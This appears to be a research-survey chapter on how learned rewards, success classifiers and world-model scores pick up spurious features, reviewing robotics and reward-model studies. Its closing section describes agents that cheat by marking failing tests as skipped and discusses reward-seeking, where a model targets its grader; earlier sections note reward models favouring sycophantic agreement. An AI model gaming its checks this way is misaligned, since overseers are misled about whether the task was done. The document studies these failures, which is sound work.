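The experiment does not show how much harm unneeded searches could do in longer tasks. The model answered one question at a time, so an unneeded search could affect only that answer. In a task with hundreds of dependent steps, one early on could lead the agent to the wrong source and affect everything it does afterwards.

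## Experiments on learned reward functions

A reward model trained on human judgements can itself contain the spurious feature, in which case more training on the same reward will not correct the agent.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People usually compare pairs of recordings, and the reward model learns to predict their choices with the logistic formula introduced earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) is the total reward that the model gives to recording A, the formula is

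P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred recording leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

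Designers then test the model on pairs held back from training. Test accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the preferred recording the higher score. As with the lamp, high accuracy on data from the same source does not show that the model has found the causes of preference. The test also covers only existing recordings, while an agent that optimises the reward may behave in ways nobody has recorded.

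Suppose a robot arm has to reach a target, and the model learns the reward −distance + 0.05 × speed. If distances in the recordings range from 0 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 2, speed adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which recording scores higher. But an arm that can spin at a speed of 100 earns 5 from speed, more than it loses by missing the target.

### Robots trained on learned rewards

Tien and colleagues found a failure much like this in simulation. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the pairs and judge the final policies but never gave to the agent.

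To get recordings of varying quality, they ran an expert policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. The largest dataset had 324 recordings, which make 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three seeds. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the learned reward first and the true reward second.

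| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one. Poor policy training therefore cannot be the explanation, and a stronger optimiser would not have helped.

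The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. It correctly scored recordings of an arm that only folded up below recordings of an arm that reached the target.

In Feeding, the model made a different mistake. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth in any direction, but the model learned a signed difference, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does affect the true reward, so the model misrepresented a real cause rather than relying on an irrelevant feature like the lamp.

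### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs to the reward model, the quality of the labels and the amount of data. Some inputs, which they call distractor features, have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these include the joint angles and speeds, and the resulting policy's performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed more of them. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, as one would expect if the main error involved the spoon's position.

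Noisy preferences also made policies much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated people who choose at random when two recordings are close, give less weight to early events, skip pairs of bad recordings, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Those who chose at random in close cases mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and reward models trained on their choices tested at least as well as models trained on perfect labels. One set of models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% validation accuracy that were trained on less data.

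Missing information reduced success most in Feeding. In runs separate from those in the table, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that affected the preferences, including the food. Without some of that information, success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited observations, so the robot could feed the person without the missing information, but the reward model couldn't learn the correct reward without it.

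More data helped in only some tasks. The success rate in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching it never rose above 1.3%, and in Reacher the true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest. More pairs from the same source can make the estimate of a misleading correlation more precise without including any case that contradicts it.

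Itch Scratching may also have been hard because detecting a scratch requires combining several measurements. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, moves far enough from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had these measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that reward models rely on a few variables that correlate with reward throughout a recording, and so miss a cause that depends on many variables.

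HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run fast, is a partial counterexample. With 780 pairs, the learned reward again scored the worse policy higher. With 52,326 pairs, it correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward higher (816 against 191). The policy trained on the learned reward still did badly, but here the cause was policy training. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs, so the model had little to get wrong.

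### How optimisation leaves the data

A reward model is most reliable near the recordings it was trained on. Policy training rewards any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour whose score is too high. As the policy repeats that behaviour, it spends more time in situations that are rare or absent in the recordings, where the scores are even less reliable. In offline preference learning, nobody labels these new situations, so nothing corrects the scores.

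Tien and colleagues measured this drift by training a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the reward model's training data from those that the policy produced. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model could observe all the causes of preference and 45.7 when it could not. Noisy labels raised it from 4.7 to 13.2. In Itch Scratching, the divergence was 15.6 without the extra input for scratches and 8.6 with it.

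The pattern has exceptions. Removing distractors in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0, and noisy labels slightly lowered it in Reacher with the largest dataset. A large divergence is therefore a warning sign but not a measure of how bad the policy is. A policy also has to behave somewhat differently from the recordings to outperform them.

A second measurement shows more directly why tests on recorded data can mislead. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and actions, ignoring differences that would not change which policies are best. The researchers used it to compare each learned reward in Feeding with the true reward.

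| Labels used to train the reward model | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the recordings, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies produced. An evaluator with access only to the recordings would have chosen the worse reward model.

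### Planted correlations in small grids

The robot tasks had only the correlations that happened to be in the recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* deliberately added correlations to six small grid tasks. Three use the water ripples described earlier, where calm water is correlated with having reached the goal. In the other three, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training environments, but can have any position or colour in the test.

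With the standard method, the average return over five seeds was 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2) in an empty grid with ripples and 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) in a version with lava to avoid. The spread is this large because the reward model learned to reward reaching the goal in some runs and calm water in others. The agent could get calm water by standing still anywhere. As in the colour and shape experiments, the training data did not determine which feature the reward model learned, so it varied by chance between runs.

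In the position and colour tasks, having 10% exceptions often did not prevent the mistake, although a much smaller share greatly reduced it in CoinRun. A reward model learns only from the pairs it is shown, so an unusual goal helps only if some pair compares reaching it with going to the usual place. The study did not test whether this explains the difference.

### Why length can earn a positive weight

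A reward model for a chatbot is usually a pretrained language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. People, or other language models, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons with the same logistic formula. Its score then guides the chatbot's training. The best-known spurious features are length, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

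Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, built a simulation that shows how length can earn a positive weight even if nobody cares about it. It is a constructed case with simulated numbers, not a measurement of a real reward model. Its causal graph has these arrows:

content ← user engagement → length

content → human preference

A user's engagement makes responses both better and longer. Preference Y depends only on content C, through Y = 2C + noise, so making a response longer without changing its content would leave Y unchanged.

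The reward model's inputs are the exact length L and an imperfect measurement of content, Ĉ = C + δ, where δ is random error. Fokoué fitted an ordinary linear regression of Y on Ĉ and L. The fitted weight on length was about 0.53, although length has no causal effect.

The weight arises because length helps to correct the measurement of content. Take two responses with the same measured content, one long and one short. The long one probably came from a more engaged user, so its true content is probably better than the measurement indicates, and people will on average prefer it. A regression that aims only to predict preference should use that information. In general, the weight on length is

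2 · Cov(C, L) · Var(δ) / [Var(Ĉ) · Var(L) − Cov(C, L)²].

The weight on length is zero if length and content are unrelated, or if content is measured exactly. To use simpler numbers than Fokoué's, suppose content C and length L each have a variance of 2, their covariance is 1, and the measurement error δ has a variance of 1. The weight on length is then 0.4, and the weight on measured content falls from 2 to 1.2.

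This regression would do better in a test on similar data than the best regression that ignores length. Their average squared errors are 2.4 and about 2.67, leaving out the noise in preference itself, which no model can predict.

Fokoué's weight on length becomes a problem when a chatbot optimises the score, because adding 10 units of length raises the score by 5.3 without helping the user. Length is evidence of good content only when engagement determines it, and padding adds length regardless of engagement.

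Real annotators may also contribute to the problem. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, draw a graph with an additional arrow, from features such as style and length to annotators' scores. If annotators favour long answers, length is a cause of the scores, and lengthening an answer would raise its score. Length would still be spurious with respect to what the designer wants. Measuring content better would fix the problem in Fokoué's simulation but not this one. Detecting this problem requires an independent standard of quality, such as whether an answer is correct.

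Some of the correlation between length and reward is justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 findings by Hu and colleagues that scores rise with length when the added text is informative. It also cites a 2026 result that the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A reward model that ignored length could therefore undervalue answers that are long because they are thorough.

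### Measurements on language-model rewards

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To separate length from correctness, they gave each model three answers to each school maths problem: one wrong, one correct and concise, and one correct and wordy. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the wordy correct answers 477. A model that scores only correctness should score the concise and wordy correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

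None of the five did. The oldest model was no better than chance at the shorter lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less likely to choose a correct answer if it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

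The leading model penalised wordiness in the controlled test, but a simple correlation would have hidden this reversal. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the model's scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). The two tests use different prompts, but a positive correlation can also arise because longer answers are often better, and only the controlled test holds correctness fixed.

The same study measured several other features:

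- Hedging: when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.
- Agreement: the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate for the leading model was 31%.
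- Writing style: scores correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some pairs of reward model and language model.

Agreement with the user is hard to classify as simply spurious, because a user's suggestion is sometimes right and an unsure reward model has good reason to use it. Fein and colleagues excluded most such cases by including only questions that the model could already answer. Even when the user suggested the right answer, the oldest model chose it only 60% of the time, so correct and incorrect suggestions could both disturb its scores.

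In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a spurious feature in the training data instead of measuring one that models had picked up by themselves. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, so when only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. A standard reward model was 59.2% accurate on this test, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. Guessing would score 50%, so the phrase removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

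Telling the labeller what to value may not keep spurious features out of a learned reward function. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared responses using a constitution, a written statement of how an assistant should behave. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them against the evidence, but the reward model fitted to these comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

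Most of these results are about scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. How much a chatbot exploits a feature also depends on how strongly training optimises the score and how easily the chatbot can produce the feature (length and agreement are both easy).

### Learned success classifiers

A success classifier estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded. An agent trained on its output maximises the average estimate, which equals the real probability of success only if the classifier's errors average to zero over the agent's own attempts.

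Some systems use such estimates to search for a solution without further training. Song and colleagues study a set-up in which a language model proposes several next steps in a maths problem, a learned model scores each partial solution for correctness, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. In one example, a step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The step scored 0.973, and the system gave a wrong final answer. This single case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows how a search can select a step because the learned model scored it wrongly.

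Better measurements come from robotics, where developers increasingly use vision-language models as success classifiers that take camera images and a written instruction as input. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot policies on Robometer, which takes eight images from an attempt and estimates the probability of success at the last one. The robot had to open the middle drawer. If it opened the upper drawer and failed at the task, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure. They took the real outcomes from the simulator, and Robometer had no access to them.

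Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the percentage-point changes after training on each reward.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Real task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

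Only the reward differed between these runs, so the reward must have caused the additional wrong-object failures. A developer who monitored only the success rate would have thought training was working as intended.

The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. These made up about 17% of the initial policy's failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

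Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result about training that penalises departures from the initial policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β).

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so successes and wrong-object failures should both become more common, while attempts that achieve little become less common. If β = 0.5 and every attempt earned the average score for its type, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% of attempts, and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 23%. A reward function can therefore make wrong-object failures more common even if it scores successes higher.

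With a weaker penalty, the very highest scores matter most. In a separate experiment, the researchers used training to select among 24 fixed ways of starting the policy's motion generator. One algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring options, and in both of its runs wrong-object failures became dominant and success fell. An early rise in success therefore does not guarantee that further optimisation is safe.

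When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It seems to have recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. Every successful attempt at this task involves opening a drawer, but an attempt succeeds only if it opens the right one.

A second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a similar-looking decoy cube nearby, shows a clearer spurious feature. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. The initial policy also chose cubes by position. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy was in the favoured position, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the same flaw in the reward model helped,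 and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to 0% while success rose to 88%.

The drawer results also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials per policy, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on real completion. The last two figures differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so training on Robometer fairly clearly led to more of these failures than training on real completion, though how many more is uncertain.

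Robometer also recommends ending an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures triggered this rule, but only 73% of successes did. If an agent in a longer task used such a false signal to decide that a step was complete, it would begin the next step with the wrong drawer open. Luo and colleagues tested single short tasks, so they did not measure how such errors would accumulate.

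## Experiments on planning with learned world models

The robots trained on Robometer picked up the flaws of a learned score over many attempts. A planner uses its score every time it chooses an action, so an error in the prediction or the score can change its next action without further training.

### How search selects overestimated plans

The cross-entropy method is a common search procedure. In a typical set-up, the planner samples 300 random action sequences, runs each through the world model and scores the predicted outcomes. It keeps the best 30, samples 300 new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The agent then carries out the resulting plan, or the first part of it, and plans again.

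A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, even if its errors average zero across all plans. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.9 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1.5 if there are only 10 plans. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the search does find better plans, but on average half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage over the average plan is error.

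When the planner's error is systematic, a wider search is more likely to include a sequence affected by it. If 1% of random sequences include pressing the lamp switch and the planner overestimates all of these, a sample of 10 sequences will include at least one about 10% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

The overestimate has two parts. Write x̂ for the outcome that the world model predicts, x for the real outcome, f̂ for the planner's score and f for the correct score. Then

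f̂(x̂) − f(x) = [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)].

The first bracket is a scoring error, because the planner gives the wrong score to the outcome it predicted. Spurious reward features cause this kind of error. The second bracket is a prediction error. For the delivery robot, a reward model that gives higher scores to lit lamps causes a scoring error, and a world model that predicts the switch will deliver the parcel causes a prediction error.

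### Planning on wrong predictions

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The agent must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and its reward is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list from the current one and the agent's action. A small controller then learned to play in the predicted game.

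The predicted game was imperfect and did not even track the exact number of monsters, so the controller could raise its score by exploiting these flaws instead of learning to dodge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection that retells the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the predictions more random. This presumably helped because a trick that depends on one particular wrong prediction then stops working reliably. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another version of the work, reports that agents survived an average of 918 steps in the predicted game; an average of 750 in the real game counts as solving it. It also reports that agents trained with more randomness generally did better in the real game. Survival was the right thing to reward, so this is model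 exploitation without a spurious reward feature.

Random errors from limited data can cause similar trouble, which researchers often call planner overfitting. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) used one horizon to evaluate an agent and another for its planning. They generated random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, estimated the transition probabilities from 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state, and planned on the estimates. As the planning horizon grew, the plans kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved at first and then got worse. The best planning horizon was longer with more data.

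They argue that this happens because a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from. For a fixed reward function, they counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If the agent cares only about its immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. The number never falls as the horizon grows, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many policies and little data, a poor one is likely to look good by chance.

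Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss. If H is the effective horizon for judging the agent, h the one for planning, n the number of samples of each action in each state and R the largest possible reward, their bound simplifies to

loss ≤ R · [(H − h) + 2h² · √(C/2n)],

where C grows with the logarithm of the number of states, actions and candidate policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model. The second grows with the square of the horizon, as model error does in the safe-horizon theorem. The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. For their small environments with 20 samples, it is lowest at a planning horizon of one step, whereas their experiments favoured looking further ahead.

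Prediction errors can also compound, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the model adds an error of at most ε per step and multiplies existing errors by at most L, the total after k steps is at most ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1). For L = 1.1, the bound is about 16ε after 10 steps and 1,160ε after 50, while for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a bound of this form for models that predict the state of a network of connected parts, such as software tools that call one another. It reports that prediction error and the resulting planning losses grew with the horizon.

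However, the bound was a poor predictor of which models would fail. The estimated amplification factors were well above 1 for all seven network shapes tested, but only 5 of 21 runs diverged. The fully connected network had by far the largest factor, about 225, and none of its runs diverged.

### An accurate model that planned badly

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where more accurate world models did not make better long plans, which suggests that prediction error was not the main obstacle there. The study independently reproduces LeWorldModel, a world model that Maes and colleagues released in 2026. LeWorldModel turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding from recent ones and the agent's action.

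In the test environment, TwoRoom, a point moves around two rooms joined by a door. The planner receives an image of the goal and must bring the point within 16 units of the goal, in an arena about 192 units across. Singh took start and goal images from recorded episodes, with the goal either 25 or 100 steps after the start.

The study compared three sets of trained weights on the same 50 episodes. The "early" weights came from a training run that departed from the original method in several ways, the "corrected" weights came from a later run that fixed the main departures, and the "released" weights came from the original authors. One-step error is measured relative to the error of predicting that nothing moves, and lower is better.

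| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The models' one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For near goals, more accurate models succeeded more often, but for far goals the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, it solved 18 episodes that the corrected model did not, and the reverse happened in only one episode.

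The far goals were reachable. In a related test with goals the same number of steps away, a simple controller that knew the true positions reached all 220. Agents planning with the two more accurate models moved, but often in the wrong direction. After 50 steps they were an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, slightly further than with random actions (111 units), while the agent using the early model was 41 units away. Extra time helped the agent using the early model a great deal but made little difference to the other two.

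Singh suggested that an accurate model might give the planner sharper differences between plans and so lead it to choose extreme actions, but did not test this. The early model also predicted from only the latest image, while the other two used the last three, so the models differed in more than accuracy. Each model came from a single training run.

### When distance stands in for reachability

Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traces the failure to how the planner scored its plans. The planner chose the plan whose predicted final embedding was closest to the embedding of the goal image. It looked only 25 steps ahead, so when the goal was 100 steps away, it had to pick the best of many intermediate positions. A short horizon limits the harm from prediction errors but makes the choice of plan depend more on how its endpoint is scored.

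The corrected model's predictions were good enough for this. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was 0.189 times the error from assuming that nothing moved. But the score was not good enough, because beyond short range the distance between embeddings hardly reflected distance in the arena.

| True distance (units) | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
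| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, a position near the goal and one far from it get almost the same score. Beyond about 120, moving away can improve the score. This matches the failures with the corrected model, where 26 of the 37 unsuccessful attempts at far goals ended further from the goal than they began.

The embeddings did contain the information the planner needed, since a linear formula could recover the point's position from them with an average error of 1.7 units. But the score added up differences over all 192 numbers, most of which may have little to do with position. Singh leaves open why the embeddings are arranged this way. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and well-spread embeddings, and neither requires distant positions to be in the right order.

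Singh then tried two replacements for the score, leaving the world model unchanged. The first recovered the two positions and measured the straight-line distance between them. The second, a learned temporal cost, was a small network trained on pairs of images from the same recorded episode to estimate how many steps apart they were. The table gives results for the corrected model, with 150 steps allowed for far goals. The second column shows how much higher the score is for two positions with the wall between them than for two positions the same distance apart without the wall between them.

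| Score | Extra charge for crossing the wall | Near goals reached | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | −4% | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 24% | 98% | 98% |

With the learned temporal cost, success no longer depended on how far away the goal was. The predictions came from the same weights throughout, so the original score caused most of the failures.

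Singh argues that a planner needs to measure reachability (how many steps it takes to get somewhere) rather than proximity. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together, but the agent has to use the door to get between them. Li, Wang and Liu (2026) had made the same criticism of this kind of world model in general. Singh's argument is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weaker than the evidence against the original score. The planner using the temporal cost reached only 5 more far goals than the one using straight-line distance. Both attempted the same 50 episodes, so either 5 goals were reached only with the temporal cost and none only with straight-line distance, or the split was 6 to 1. An exact test gives p-values of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively.

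An earlier experiment also suggests that the wall was not the main problem. In the reproduction, Singh compared goals in the same room with goals in the other room at matched distances. Using the original score, the corrected model reached 14.5% of same-room goals and 20.9% of other-room goals, a difference that could easily be chance. The low success in both groups could have hidden an effect of the wall. An early model had shown a large effect (79.1% against 40.0%), but most of it disappeared when Singh corrected the scale of the actions.

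Distance between embeddings behaves much like a spurious reward feature. It tracks progress at short range, but at long range a plan can reduce it without bringing the agent closer to the goal. The example is imperfect because the designers chose this score and no network had learned from data to rely on it, which makes it reward misspecification rather than causal confusion in the terms used earlier. The score is also correct at the goal itself, where the distance is zero. The closest parallel is the feeding robot, whose reward model measured the spoon's position in a way that worked in front of the mouth but not behind it.

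### What this changes about the accuracy result

The follow-up suggests that the models differed in how well their embeddings suited the score. This could explain the reproduction's results without implying that accurate prediction does not help with long plans. For four models, including a second early one, Singh measured how well distance between embeddings ranked pairs of positions by true distance.

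| Model | Rank correlation with true distance | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.872 | 80% |
| Second early model | 0.846 | 66% |
| Corrected | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released | 0.423 | 14% |

The two orderings match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Singh also claims that less accurate models succeeded more often, but the figures do not support this, because the corrected model was more accurate than the released one and also reached more far goals. Singh gives no accuracy figure for the second early model.

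With the position-based score, the corrected model reached 88% of far goals and the released model 70%, so the more accurate of the two planned better. Singh did not try the new scores on the early models, which might also have improved, so it is too soon to conclude that accuracy predicts long-range success once the score is sound.

The cause of the poor embeddings is also uncertain. According to the follow-up, both early models used a single past image and a simpler description of actions, but the reproduction lists three past images for the second model. If the reproduction is right, the number of images cannot be the whole explanation.

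### A learned score that did worse

On the released model, the learned temporal cost reached only 34% of far goals, compared with 70% for the position-based score and 14% for the original. Singh attributes this to the network that estimated steps, which was trained on embeddings of real images but is applied to predicted embeddings during planning. Its estimates were 74% less accurate on predicted embeddings for the released model, but only 3% less accurate for the corrected model, which predicted embeddings more accurately and close to the real ones.

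Here a prediction error causes a scoring error, because the score is reliable only on embeddings like those it was trained on. The position-based score is a linear formula, so its errors on unfamiliar inputs tend to grow more gradually than a neural network's.

The explanation is incomplete, because the 34% comes from a version that Singh had already retrained on predicted embeddings. Retraining reduced the loss of accuracy from 74% to 11%. The average error on those embeddings was then 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that reached 98% of far goals with the corrected model. Average error on recorded episodes therefore did not predict how useful the score would be. One possible reason, which Singh did not test, is that the retraining data used recorded actions, while a planner searches through many other sequences and may select those that the network misjudges.

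These results come from one simple environment. They show that a faulty score can account for most of a planner's long-range failures, but not how often it does so in other tasks.

### Similar optimism across planners

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested whether a stronger search method is more overoptimistic, as one might expect if search exploits errors. In the simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The world model, reward and value estimates all came from recorded data, so the planner could not correct them by trying new actions.

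Younger compared two kinds of planner. Sampling planners, such as the cross-entropy method, try many action sequences and concentrate on the best. The gradient-based planner uses the learned networks' gradients to find small changes that would improve a plan. In principle, this could lead it directly to a plan that the networks overestimate. Its main version started from a plan found by sampling.

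To measure optimism, Younger subtracted the discounted return that the robot actually received from the return that the planner had predicted.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Optimism, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Every planner overestimated its return by about 2, equal to the bonus for reaching two goals. The main gradient-based planner's overestimate was within the range of the sampling planners' at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above that range at 30, where its differences from them could be due to chance. Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more than the sampling planners did. The version without a sampled start overestimated slightly more than any other planner at 20 and 30 steps.

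This counts against the idea that gradient-based search is especially prone to exploiting errors, but does not show that search is harmless. All the planners searched, so the comparison cannot separate optimism caused by search from optimism that would appear for any plan. Some optimism was expected, because Younger deliberately fitted the value estimate to the better outcomes in the data. The sampling planners were also strong, trying at least 65,536 sequences in each of six rounds when given as much time as the gradient-based planner. With only two numbers to choose at each step, they may have found most of the same errors as the gradient-based planner. The result could be different for a robot with many joints.

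The figures also do not show that a longer horizon causes more optimism, because Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon. The figures combine prediction errors with errors in the learned reward and value, so they do not show whether any planner relied on a spurious reward feature.

The planners' estimates of safety were more reliable. Another learned network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners used it to look for plans that kept a margin. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe, so the planners did not often exploit errors in this network. The robot carried out the unsafe plans anyway because Younger had not given it a fallback for when the planner found nothing better.

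## Reports on frontier language-model agents

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues trained a model with a misleading label and counted the unneeded searches that the label caused. Outsiders can rarely do this with an AI company's most capable models. They can watch what a model does, sometimes read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and occasionally learn what the company has found in its training records. From this they can often establish that an agent cheated, but they can seldom identify what it had learned to rely on.

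### Two explanations for cheating

Suppose an agent asked to repair a program marks the failing tests to be skipped, so the test report shows no failures. The agent may have mistaken a correlate for the goal, learning to produce clean reports because they accompanied working programs in training, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Or it may have correctly inferred that an automated scorer decides the reward from the report, and acted to satisfy the scorer.

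In the second case the agent is right about what produces reward, so it is not causally confused. It may also know that skipping tests repairs nothing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its scorer ("grader" in the paper) and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the scorer rewards. The blog version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can also hack rewards through a narrow learned heuristic, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the reward process.

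The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the scorer changes:

| Change | Agent that relies on a correlate | Agent that targets the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards something else, and the agent learns of it | Keeps its habit until further training alters it | Switches to what the scorer now rewards |
| There is no scorer, and the agent knows this | Keeps its habit wherever the usual cues appear | Has no reason to cheat, but no reason to do the task either |
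| The scorer is visibly wrong | Ignores the error, unless it resembles something from training | Gives the wrong answer that the scorer accepts |

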